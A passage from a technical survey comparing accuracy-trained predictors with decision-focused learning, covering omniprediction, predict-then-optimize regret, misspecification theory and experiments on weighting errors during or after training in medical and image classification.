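| Multicalibrated predictor, best method | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Omnipredictor, 2025 method | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Best hypothesis for one known loss | 1/ε² | 4 times |

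The 2025 algorithm outputs a randomised predictor, so two identical patients can get different predictions. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) object that this complicates audits and conflicts with the aim of trustworthiness. They show how to remove the randomness without noticeably more data.

Computation is a harder constraint. The faster version of the 2025 algorithm assumes a subroutine that finds the best-fitting hypothesis after adding a cutoff, which is NP-hard even for linear scores. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) shows how to avoid this subroutine for linear scores and the regression losses mentioned above.

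### More than two outcomes

When outcomes are numbers, a single probability is no longer enough. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, describe a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes from day to day. The best amount to stock is the level that demand exceeds with a probability equal to the wholesale price. Suppose demand has a 40% chance of being zero and is otherwise spread evenly between 50 and 100 units. The retailer should stock about 83 units at a price of $0.20, about 58 at $0.50 and none at $0.70. The average demand, 45 units, is not enough to work out these amounts.

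The predictor could instead output a probability for each narrow range of demand, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of figures it outputs. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues proved that, for convex losses that don't change too steeply, about 1/ε^(2/3) figures are enough for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε for the simple method. At an error of 0.001, that is roughly 100 figures instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

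With k separate categories, Hu and colleagues need data that grow like 1/ε^(k+1), so at an error of 0.1 each additional category multiplies the data by about ten. Any method that relies on calibration and multiaccuracy needs data that grow exponentially with k, though perhaps at a different rate. When cases arrive one at a time, *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives multi-category algorithms that run efficiently whenever ordinary online learning does, but additional categories still require more data.

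### The comparison class and the loss family

An omnipredictor can be useless if the comparison class is weak. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example that can be pictured as three independent yes-or-no tests, each positive half the time, and a patient who is sick exactly when the number of positive results is even. The tests determine the outcome, but no linear score is correlated with it. Predicting 50% for everyone is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for linear scores and is an omnipredictor against them for convex losses. Adding a cutoff to a linear score gives the rule "call the patient sick if at least two tests are positive", which is wrong for only a quarter of patients, while any decision based on the constant prediction is wrong for half. The guarantee doesn't cover that rule because the comparison class contains only linear scores without cutoffs.

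An omnipredictor's output also need not be a calibrated probability. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved that moving any of an omnipredictor's predictions closer to the truth leaves it an omnipredictor. In the three-test example, raising the prediction to 100% for every sick patient and leaving it at 50% for the healthy only improves decisions, but the average prediction becomes 75% when half the patients are sick. If doctors will read the predictions as probabilities, the hospital has to require calibration as well.

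The choice of loss family matters most when cases arrive in an order that nobody controls. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) proved in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* that no forecaster can then match even two linear predictors on all bounded proper losses at once. After T cases, the forecaster trails by at least T/12 on some loss, so the average gap never falls below 1/12. The proof uses losses that jump at an arbitrary threshold, chosen after the fact. If a hospital lists its possible thresholds in advance, such as every whole percentage from 1 to 99, its average gap shrinks like 1/√T.

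Costs may also differ between cases, as with the bank that loses more on a large fraudulent payment. The basic definition uses the same loss function for everybody, but *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends it to loss functions that depend on information about the individual.

### Changed populations and changed outcomes

The standard guarantee for a trained predictor assumes that future patients come from the same distribution as the training data. If a hospital starts to see more elderly patients but the risk for any given patient stays the same, the guarantee can still hold, provided the engineers allowed for that kind of shift in training. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) allows for such shifts with a class of possible reweightings of the population, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives related conditions for multicalibration.

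A new strain of bacteria could instead raise the risk for the same patients. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to such changes by letting the subgroups depend on outcomes as well as features. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because it ensures only that post-processing the predictions could barely improve them in the new population. A newly trained model might still do better.

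No version of the guarantee covers a rule that changes which outcome matters. A loss can assign any penalties to decisions about pneumonia, but the outcome y is still pneumonia. Suppose a regulator tells hospitals to decide by the chance that a patient will need intensive care. Two patients who each have a 7% chance of pneumonia might have a 0.2% and a 3% chance of needing intensive care. Every post-processing function assigns both patients the same action, because its only input is the 7%. To follow the new rule, the hospitals need to collect new labels and train again, whereas a new loss would only require a different k_ℓ. The company that decides to forbid questions about drug doses also has to collect new labels and retrain.

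Finer labels can turn some changes in the outcome of interest into changes in the loss function. If the training data distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia, a later rule to treat only the bacterial form can be applied by giving viral cases the same losses as healthy ones. Likewise, a company that labels drug doses, weapons and medical advice separately can forbid any one of them later without retraining. Separate yes-or-no predictors for each category avoid the exponential growth in the data needed, but they don't give the probability that a text falls into two categories at once. Neither approach helps with a distinction missing from the labels.

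## Theory and experiments on training for the decision itself

A developer who knows exactly which decision a model will serve can train it for that decision, and doesn't need a predictor that works for many loss functions. Operations researchers, who study problems such as routing, stocking and scheduling, have developed this approach since the late 2010s. Their results are the strongest technical case against separation.

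### When the more accurate forecast gives the worse decision

Researchers call the separated approach *predict-then-optimize*. A model forecasts the unknown quantities, such as the travel time on each road, and a solver finds the decision that would be best if the forecasts were right. Engineers train the model for accuracy, usually by minimising its squared error. In *decision-focused learning*, they instead train it on the quality of the decisions that follow from its forecasts.

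The usual measure of that quality is *decision regret*. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the forecast costs, and w*(c) the decision that is best when the costs are c. Then

regret = (true cost of w*(ĉ)) − (true cost of w*(c)).

Regret is zero whenever the forecast leads to the best decision, however wrong the forecast is.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates the gap between accuracy and regret with a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost. In a version with numbers added here, a motorway always takes 30 minutes, and the time on a valley road depends on the rain. Four rain levels, numbered 0 to 3, are equally common, and the model can only fit a straight line to the valley road's times. Line A, 6 + 26 × rain, has the lowest squared error of any straight line. Line B is 15 + 10 × rain.

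| Rain level | True time on valley road | Line A | Line B | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 15 | Valley |
| 1 | 20 | 32 | 25 | Valley |
| 2 | 40 | 58 | 35 | Motorway |
| 3 (flood) | 100 | 84 | 45 | Motorway |

Line A has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15 minutes, and line B has one of 28. But at rain level 1, line A predicts 32 minutes for the valley road, so the driver takes the motorway and loses 10 minutes. Line A's average regret is 2.5 minutes. With line B, the driver takes the right route every time. Its forecast of 45 minutes in a flood is 55 minutes too low, but still high enough to keep the driver off the valley road.

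Training on regret is harder than training on squared error because a small change in the forecast usually leaves the decision, and therefore the regret, unchanged. There is then no signal about which way to adjust the weights. Most researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, such as the widely used SPO+, a convex loss that is never lower than the regret. Many of these methods also have to run the solver repeatedly during training.

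Regret also does little to keep forecasts realistic. If a model multiplies all its cost forecasts by ten, every decision stays the same. In a budget allocation experiment in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), the true totals for most channels were below 1, but a network trained on decisions predicted at least 13 for all of them. It still allocated the budget better than networks trained for accuracy.

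### Right and wrong model families

A model family is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data, and *misspecified* if none does. The straight lines in the example are misspecified, but a model with a separate number for each rain level would be well specified.

In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved that, for smooth decision problems with nonlinear costs and enough data, whether the model family is well specified determines which approach performs better. If it is well specified, it is better to fit the model by maximum likelihood and optimise afterwards. The regret from this approach is no more likely to exceed any given level than the regret from integrated training, which picks the parameters that would have led to the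 lowest-cost decisions on past data.

Both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so maximum likelihood's advantage is a constant factor. It has this advantage because it uses all the information in the data about the parameters, and in large samples no standard method estimates them more precisely. Training on decisions discards some of that information. For example, it treats a flood day when the valley road took 100 minutes the same as one when it took 90, because the driver should have avoided the road on both days.

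If the model family is misspecified, the order reverses and integrated training does better. With more data, accuracy training converges to the most accurate line, while integrated training converges to the line that gives the best decisions. In the route example, regret settles at 2.5 minutes for accuracy training and zero for integrated training, and no amount of data closes that gap. A straight line has only two parameters and can't be accurate everywhere, so it should be accurate around 30 minutes, where the decision changes.

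In the 2023 result, the ranking of the two methods reverses at the slightest misspecification, which, taken literally, would make separation the wrong choice for almost every real model. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) replaced this abrupt reversal with a gradual comparison for finite samples. They split each method's regret into terms of decreasing size, the largest being the regret that remains with unlimited data. Integrated training always does at least as well as separation on the two largest terms, a result they call a "universal double benefit".

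When the family contains the truth, these two terms vanish, and the remaining term favours fitting first. When the family is only nearly right, fitting first can keep its advantage because it produces very large regrets less often. When the family is severely misspecified, there is a range of regret levels that fitting first almost always exceeds and integrated training almost never does.

### Benchmarks with a fixed task

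Experiments on fixed tasks mostly agree with this theory. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, networks trained for accuracy almost always predicted better than networks trained for decision quality but led to worse decisions. In one comparison, a network trained for decision quality achieved about 2.7 times the objective value of the same network trained for accuracy.

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, varied how badly the model was misspecified. Their first task was to find the lowest-cost route across a grid of 25 junctions and 40 roads. They generated the road costs from five features with a polynomial of degree 2, 4, 6 or 8, but every method had to use a linear model, which fits worse as the degree rises. Each method trained on 1,000 examples. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the lowest possible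 cost. PEAR, their own method, identifies the part of the forecast error that can affect the decision and trains mainly on that part.

| Degree of polynomial | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 15.43 | 4.40 | 4.25 |

Training took 6 to 9 seconds with squared error, 23 to 38 with PEAR and more than 40 with SPO+. The gain from decision-focused training is negligible at degree 2 and large at degree 8, as the theory predicts. But the large gain depends on the researchers' choice to restrict the model. An engineer with these data could switch to a more flexible one and keep training for accuracy.

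The result was weaker on real data. On a task of choosing which of 372 properties to build within a budget, PEAR had a regret of 0.51%, compared with 1.22% for training on squared error, but the results varied by almost as much between the five runs. Two of the five decision-focused methods did worse than squared error.

### Changing the task after training

Suppose the decision in the route example changes because roadworks double the motorway time to 60 minutes. A driver using line A now chooses correctly at every rain level. Line B still forecasts 45 minutes for the flooded valley road, so a driver using it takes that road and loses 40 minutes, which makes the average regret 10 minutes.

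Few experiments have tested this on trained models. Lee and colleagues point out that most evaluations of decision-focused learning keep the constraints fixed. They ran three tests in which the constraints changed after training but the process generating the costs did not.

For the route task, they trained the models on trips from the top left of the grid to the bottom right and tested them on trips from the bottom left to the top right. The second task was a knapsack problem, in which the solver picks the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. They trained the models with a limit of half the total weight, then tightened or loosened it. These are the regrets at degree 8, in per cent:

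| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, original direction | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Routes, new direction | 14.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| Knapsack, original 50% limit | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Knapsack, 30% limit | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Knapsack, 90% limit | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

On the new routes, squared error beat all five decision-focused methods at every degree. At degree 2, SPO+ had gained only 0.015 percentage points from training on the decision before the routes changed. Afterward, its regret rose to 9.4%, while the regret for squared error stayed at 0.14%.

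The cause is probably errors that cancelled out during training. Suppose a model overstates the travel time on every road into a junction by 10 minutes and understates it on every road out by 10 minutes. Any trip through the junction uses one road of each kind, so the errors never affect a decision and training on regret does not penalise them. When traffic on the vertical roads reverses, some trips enter and leave by two overstated roads and others by two understated ones, and the solver picks the wrong route. Squared error penalises such errors whether or not they affect the current task.

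The knapsack results are more favourable to decision-focused learning. PEAR still beat squared error at every limit in the table, perhaps because changing the limit only moves the cutoff along the same ranking of items. But at the 90% limit, where the task is to choose the few items to leave out, the other four decision-focused methods did worse than squared error at every degree.

The third test used S&P 100 shares. Lee and colleagues trained the models to choose portfolios without short selling, then allowed it. Training on squared error gave the highest regret of the four methods when short selling was banned (91%, against 85% for PEAR) and the lowest at every short-selling limit tested (138% against 153% at the loosest). None of the models forecast returns well, so this is the weakest of the three tests.

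A similar trade-off exists for generative models. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) describes a way to build constraints into training, but says one of the strongest arguments for applying them at sampling time instead is that the model can then handle arbitrary new constraints.

### Training for a range of preferences

In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) changed the preferences rather than the constraints. Their models predict how a patient's condition will change under each treatment, and a planner uses those predictions to choose a course of treatment for a given set of preferences. If the preferences change, the planner runs again with the same model.

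In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a simulated cancer patient receiving chemotherapy. The planner weighed tumour shrinkage against the concentration of the drug, which causes side effects. They trained linear models, which were too simple to capture the simulated disease, with a weight of 0.75 on shrinkage and tested them with weights from 0.5 to 1. Several decision-focused models that performed equally well at 0.75 performed very differently at other weights.

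The same thing can happen with routes. Line C, 8 + 20 × rain, leads to the right choice at every rain level, both when the motorway takes 30 minutes and when it takes 60. Training on the 30-minute decision gives no reason to prefer line C to line B, because both have zero regret on that decision.

Sharma and colleagues address this problem by training the model for average performance over a range of preferences, with a minimum standard at the original one. For simulated patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, plans based on this robust model shrank the tumour by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. With more doses, both reduced it by about 50%.

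However, the robust model predicts the drug's concentration poorly. Its typical error was 1.70, compared with 0.14 for the model trained for accuracy and 3.94 for the ordinary decision-focused model. The robust model overestimates the concentration late in treatment, which makes the planner hold back doses when side effects matter. The plans are better, but their caution comes from this overestimate, and the predictions would mislead a doctor who read them directly.

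Sharma and colleagues tested the models on records from 5,939 intensive-care stays. They trained the models for blood pressure and kidney function, then shifted the weight toward oxygen and consciousness. The decision-focused model's performance dropped sharply. The accuracy-trained model was less sensitive to the shift but performed poorly throughout, and the robust model did best. These results are estimates from past treatment decisions, since no patient received the recommended treatments.

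*Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize* (2022) applies the same idea to several optimisation tasks at once, and reports that joint training helps most when data are scarce and there are many tasks. In both methods the developer has to specify the tasks or the range of preferences before training, so neither helps much with a rule that nobody anticipated.

### Retraining as the objective moves

Another way to handle changing objectives is to keep training the model. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that makes a forecast and a decision in each round, then receives the true costs and updates the model. The costs may change from round to round in ways nobody controls.

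Capitaine and colleagues give the first performance guarantees for this setting. One guarantee compares their algorithm with a sequence of models, each the best for its round. Let P be the total distance that the best parameters move over T rounds. The bound on the algorithm's average shortfall shrinks roughly like ((1 + P)/T)^(1/4), down to a floor set by the quality of the optimisation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds if the best parameters stay fixed, and the bound doesn't shrink at all if they keep moving at a steady pace.

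In a 5,000-round simulation, the system had to choose the cheapest of several items using a linear model, although the true costs were far from linear. Both of Capitaine and colleagues' algorithms chose cheaper items than a model updated for accuracy, but their forecasts were less accurate.

The method needs a lot of feedback and computation. After each round, the system must be told how well every option would have done, including those it didn't choose, and find a near-best solution to a difficult optimisation problem. The guarantees assume that the set of permitted options stays the same, so they don't cover a new rule that forbids one of them. The model also adapts only as feedback arrives, whereas a hospital can change a threshold and apply it to the next patient.

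As a compromise, *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the accuracy-trained model and trains a small correction layer on decision quality. The layer multiplies each forecast by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the typical error can rise by at most ε times the typical size of the forecasts. With ε at 10%, the layer could lower line A's forecast of 32 minutes to 29, enough to correct the decision at rain level 1. When the roadworks start, the engineers can remove or retrain the layer and keep line A. This still separates prediction from policy, but part of the policy layer is itself a trained model.

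### Why the theorems disagree

These results seem to contradict Gans's Theorem 2, under which preference-free training is at least as good for every decision. The two literatures make different assumptions about what the model predicts, how the user reads its output and what limits its learning.

In Gans's main theorems the outcome is yes or no, so one probability describes its whole distribution. A forecast of average demand, as in the retailer example, can be perfectly accurate and still omit information needed for the decision. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) studies this problem separately from estimation error. Even if both approaches predict their targets without error, predicting first can lead to worse decisions because its target is the wrong one. Liu explains that the average is enough when costs are linear. For other costs, the separated model may have to predict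 the whole distribution, which takes more data and computing.

Systematic errors in a predictor's output also do no harm in Gans's theorems, because Gans assumes that the user corrects for them. In predict-then-optimize, the solver uses each forecast without correcting it, which causes all of line A's regret. A driver who noticed that the valley road takes 20 minutes whenever line A forecasts 32 would choose correctly every time. Correcting one forecast this way is easy, but correcting the forecasts for 40 roads at once is much harder.

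Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks cases in the wrong order. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with two readings, a linear model trained on the decision at a 10% threshold can learn the best rule, 9x₁ ≥ x₂, exactly. If the two readings vary in the same way across patients, ordinary logistic regression instead produces a score based on x₁ − x₂. That score can give the best rule for a 50% threshold, but no cutoff on it gives the best rule for 10%.

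Each model is better at one of the two thresholds, so the convex order doesn't rank them and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Curello and Sinander's result for two outcomes doesn't apply either, because it requires a learning cost averaged over beliefs, and restricting the model to be linear is not such a cost. The hospital should train on the decision if it is certain to keep the 10% threshold, since a later move to 50% would require a new model.

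An omnipredictor whose comparison class contains the linear rules would do nearly as well as the best linear rule at each threshold, 10% and 50%, because its training isn't confined to linear models. Decision-focused learning therefore has a clear advantage over accuracy training with a limited model, but not over every kind of separation. The omniprediction guarantees are practical only for predicting a single number or a few categories, while a route planner has to forecast the costs of dozens of roads together.

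## Experiments on weighting errors during or after training

Decision-focused learning helps most when a model is too simple for its data. Deep neural networks are much more flexible, so they may gain less from including the user's weighting of errors in training. In November 2025, Autor and colleagues tested this on medical images and photographs. Networks trained without the weighting did better, even on the weighted loss that the other networks had been trained to minimise.

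### Applying a 99-to-1 weight in two ways

The first task was to identify the disease, if any, on a chest X-ray. Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer network on 70% of 91,324 images, each labeled with a single disease or "no finding". The second task was to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. For this they fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image model from the same family as today's language models, on both datasets.

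In most of the experiments, one class had 99 times the weight of every other class. For the X-rays, that class was pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or infiltration (cloudy patches in the lung). For the photographs, Autor and colleagues chose the hardest class in each collection, which was cats in one and maple trees in the other.

One arm of the experiment trained on the weighted loss. The other trained on the ordinary log loss and converted its predictions afterwards. If q_y is the predicted probability of class y and w_y is the weight of that class, the converted prediction is

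p_y = w_y q_y / (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_m q_m).

This extends the inflated score s(q) to any number of classes. Suppose the network gives an X-ray a 4% chance of pneumonia, a 36% chance of infiltration and a 60% chance of no finding. A weight of 99 on pneumonia raises its 4% to 80%, and the system reports pneumonia. A weight of 9 raises it only to 27%, and the system reports "no finding".

Autor and colleagues scored both arms on separate test images. The *weighted loss* measures the quality of the probabilities. *Classification utility* depends only on the final answers, with each correct answer counted by the weight of its class. The table gives averages over five training runs. In the "all classes" row, each class has a weight inversely proportional to its frequency.

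| Emphasised class | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All classes (X-rays) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
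| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighting errors after training gave the lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower, and it was lower in every run and at every epoch (one pass through the training data). For infiltration, the loss was only 1.4% lower, and the two arms' runs overlapped.

The gains in utility are much smaller. On the cat task, the loss fell by 27%, but utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989. With these weights, a system that called every photograph a cat would score 0.917. Each additional cat labelled correctly among the 10,000 test images adds about 0.0009, so the gain is equivalent to about one more correct cat label. For maple trees, it is equivalent to about two more correct labels. Someone who uses only the labels would hardly notice the difference, although better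 probabilities could matter to someone who uses them directly.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues use their distinction between choosing and learning to explain the result. In an MIT lecture, *Roy Models Part 2*, Autor (2026) describes the two tasks with an ROC curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of sick patients that a system catches against the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags. Choosing means picking a point on the curve, while learning determines how good the curve is.

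The lecture applies the same distinction to people. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied 4.7 million cases read by 3,199 radiologists in the US veterans' health system. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. If they had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, so some radiologists must have had a worse ROC curve than others.

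A 99-to-1 weight leads a network to the right point on its curve, but it can also weaken the training signal for improving the curve. The lowest expected weighted loss the network can achieve depends on the class probabilities, and its slope with respect to the probability of class y is −w_y · log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network outputs for y. A larger weight raises this slope directly, but it also pushes p_y toward 1, where the logarithm is close to zero. If only pneumonia has any weight, the network can achieve zero loss by outputting "pneumonia" for every image, so it has nothing to learn.

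To see the size of the effect, suppose a group of patients has an average risk of 50%, and the network could learn to split it into halves with risks of 20% and 80%. The split lowers the average loss by 0.193 under the ordinary log loss, but by only 0.008 with weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1. The weighted gain is small because the network would give the undivided group a score of 99% and the two halves scores of 96% and 99.7%. At very low risks, the weights instead strengthen the incentive to separate groups, as the curvature calculation showed.

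### Other explanations for the gap

Unweighted predictions without the conversion did worse than weighted training on both measures, so removing the weights from training without applying them afterwards makes the results worse.

Autor and colleagues use this result to argue against a simpler statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They reason that if this were the explanation, an unweighted network should do better even without conversion. This argument seems weak, because the weighted loss rewards inflated scores, so unconverted probabilities will do badly on it however precise they are.

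Noise could explain part of the gap. The X-ray networks trained on batches of 16 images, and only 0.3% of the images show pneumonia, so about one batch in 21 contains a case. In such a batch, the pneumonia image usually carries 87% of the weight. Updates that depend so heavily on single images could harm training even if the incentive to learn stayed the same. Autor and colleagues scaled the weights to equalise the two arms' starting losses, but they used the same standard training settings for both without tuning them for each arm.

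They also didn't recalibrate either arm on held-out data, so the weighted network may have learned as much as the other one but produced less well-calibrated scores, for example by being too confident. Gans's proposed test avoids this problem by calibrating both models' scores before comparing them.

The published figures are each run's best result on the test images, but a hospital would have to decide when to stop training without knowing those results. Choosing results this way can't explain the lower pneumonia loss, which held at every epoch, but it makes the utility figures less reliable. The test set contains about 18,000 X-rays, of which about 55 show pneumonia, and the rise in utility from 0.292 to 0.309 corresponds to fewer than 15 of them. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that utility depends heavily on single images of the weighted class.

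A ratio of 99 to 1 is also extreme. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that the average radiologist acts as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The earlier experiment by Caplin and colleagues had two outcomes and used milder weights, and the losses differed by less than half a percent. Autor and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the problem grows with the number of classes.

### If the weights change after training

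These experiments never changed the error weights after training, so they directly show only that applying the weights after training helps when the objective is fixed. They imply fairly strongly that it would also help when the objective changes, because unweighted training doesn't depend on the weights. If a hospital moved its emphasis from pneumonia to cardiomegaly, it could convert the same unweighted network's predictions with new weights and expect a loss of about 0.383, compared with 0.401 for a network newly trained for cardiomegaly. But the experiments don't show how well the old pneumonia-weighted network would do on cardiomegaly after a similar conversion.

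*Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) describes an early test of changing the objective after training. Its method, ICET, builds decision trees that account for the costs of both errors and medical or other tests. The experiment trained ICET with a penalty of $100 per error and then evaluated it with other penalties. The results suggested that ICET remains usable when the estimated penalty is unreliable, and that understating the penalty in training might sometimes help. A model trained with particular costs may therefore remain usable when those costs change moderately.

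### Costs that vary from case to case

Separation had done well in an earlier comparison with more realistic costs. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) used nine public data sets on fraud, marketing, customer loss and credit. The costs varied between cases. For example, a missed fraud cost the amount of the payment, while an investigation cost a fixed sum. The table shows average savings relative to the cheaper of two simple rules, acting on every case or on none. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the cheaper rule.

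| Model | Plain loss, cutoff 0.5 | Plain loss, cost-based threshold | Weighted loss, cutoff 0.5 | Weighted loss, cost-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The best results came from training on the plain loss and calculating a separate threshold for each case. For the neural network, a single threshold based on average costs reduced the savings from 0.41 to 0.35. The choice of threshold generally mattered more than the choice of loss.

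In the last column, the engineer has counted the costs twice, by inflating the scores in training and then lowering the threshold. Recalibrating the scores before applying the threshold brought the savings back to 0.36 or 0.37. After recalibration, the weighted neural network also had the same average Brier score as the plain one, 0.07. Here, the weights seem to have distorted the reported scores more than they distorted what the network had learned.

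Once the decision threshold was set correctly, only logistic regression benefited from including costs in training. Training it directly on expected cost raised its savings from 0.36 to 0.38. This fits the theory for misspecified models, and Vanderschueren and colleagues note that including costs in training can give better results when a model is misspecified.

Separating the model from the policy is harder when nobody knows, at the time of the decision, how serious an error would be. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) derives some of its error weights from disagreement between annotators. If all ten annotators call a comment toxic, misclassifying it is a serious error, but if they split six to four, either answer is defensible. The training examples have these weights, but a policy layer can't look them up for a comment that nobody has rated.

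Weighting the training loss gave inconsistent results. It reduced the cost-weighted error from 4.16% to 3.55% for photographs of injured turkeys but raised it from 10.39% to 11.08% for those of wild and cultivated plants. It made little difference for toxic comments or high blood pressure. The plant experiment had trained only the final layer, and when Kang and Mussmann trained the whole network, weighting reduced the error from 9.34% to 8.77%. They suggest that weighting helps when a model can predict the costs from its inputs. In synthetic data built to have this property, weighting cut the error by 20%.

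Some older work favours using costs during training. *Cost-aware Pre-training for Multiclass Cost-sensitive Deep Learning* (2015) reports that deep networks did better when costs were used in both pre-training and training. Such a result counts against separation only if the networks trained without costs are also given a decision rule that uses them. Vanderschueren and colleagues complain that researchers often compare new cost-sensitive methods only with versions that ignore costs.

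In *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification*, Jan (2017) found that training on a mixture of costs and plain error rates produced fewer errors than training on the costs alone, at similar or sometimes lower cost. Jan compares training on exact costs to fitting data without regularisation.

### Rebalanced data and learned features

Medical researchers still often rebalance the training data when a disease is rare, with much the same aim as weighting the loss. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten data sets with 605,842 patients. They made the two outcomes equally common by duplicating records of patients with the rarer outcome, discarding records of patients with the more common one, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones.

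Rebalancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the drop from discarding patients was not statistically significant. The Brier score, however, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In a model of hospital deaths from sepsis, the area stayed at 0.70 with every method, while the Brier score more than tripled, from 0.067 to about 0.225.

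Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and adjusting the threshold. Recalibration might undo much of the damage, because the ranking of patients was preserved, but they didn't test this thoroughly. In one exception, a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, discarding patients improved the area under the curve from 0.88 to 0.91, although the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

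*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. It finds that, for models built from many decision trees, SMOTE typically improves ranking enough to justify a small loss of calibration. It still finds that discarding data is dangerous, especially when one outcome is very rare.

In image recognition, engineers can also separate the two stages inside a network. Most of a network's layers turn an image into a list of numerical features, and the last layer turns those features into classes. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained whole networks on data in which some classes had over 1,000 images and others had five. They then froze the features and adjusted only the last layer to treat the classes equally. Training without rebalancing the data produced the best features. Retraining the last layer took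 10 epochs, versus 90 for the whole network, and simply rescaling its weights worked well without any retraining.

*The Devil is the Classifier* (2020) found the same for text. When the last layer was trained the same way, features learned from a plain loss consistently beat features learned from a weighted one. But *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) found that a loss that adjusts for class frequencies produced a stronger first stage than plain log loss. This adjustment changes the predicted scores inside the loss, whereas Autor and colleagues multiplied each class's loss by a weight. The harm they found may therefore occur only with some ways of embedding a preference.

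### Fairness rules applied after training

Autor and colleagues see a parallel in research on algorithmic fairness. They cite Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), Menon and Williamson (2018) and Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), among others, for the finding that it is better to train a predictor without fairness constraints and adjust the decisions afterwards.

The technical reason follows from the threshold formula. Compared with sending a patient home, treating a patient with risk q saves an expected (c_FN + c_FP) · (q − t), where t is the ordinary threshold. If a fairness rule fixes how many patients a hospital treats in each group, the hospital saves most by treating the patients with the highest risks in each group. The best policy is therefore a separate threshold for each group. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have these risks:

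| Risk | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 20 |
| 12% | 20 | 0 |
| 8% | 0 | 20 |
| 4% | 40 | 60 |

With a 10% threshold for everyone, the hospital treats 60 patients in group A and 20 in group B. If a rule requires equal treatment rates, the hospital can set the thresholds at 15% for group A and 7% for group B, and treat 40 patients in each. It still treats 80 patients, but on average 13.6 of them are sick instead of 14.4. If the rule changes to require equal miss rates, the hospital can change the thresholds and keep the predictor.

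A model trained to satisfy the first rule would need retraining for the second. If it couldn't use group membership, it would also have to raise the treatment rate in group B through other features that are more common there. This could put some patients ahead of higher-risk patients in the same group.

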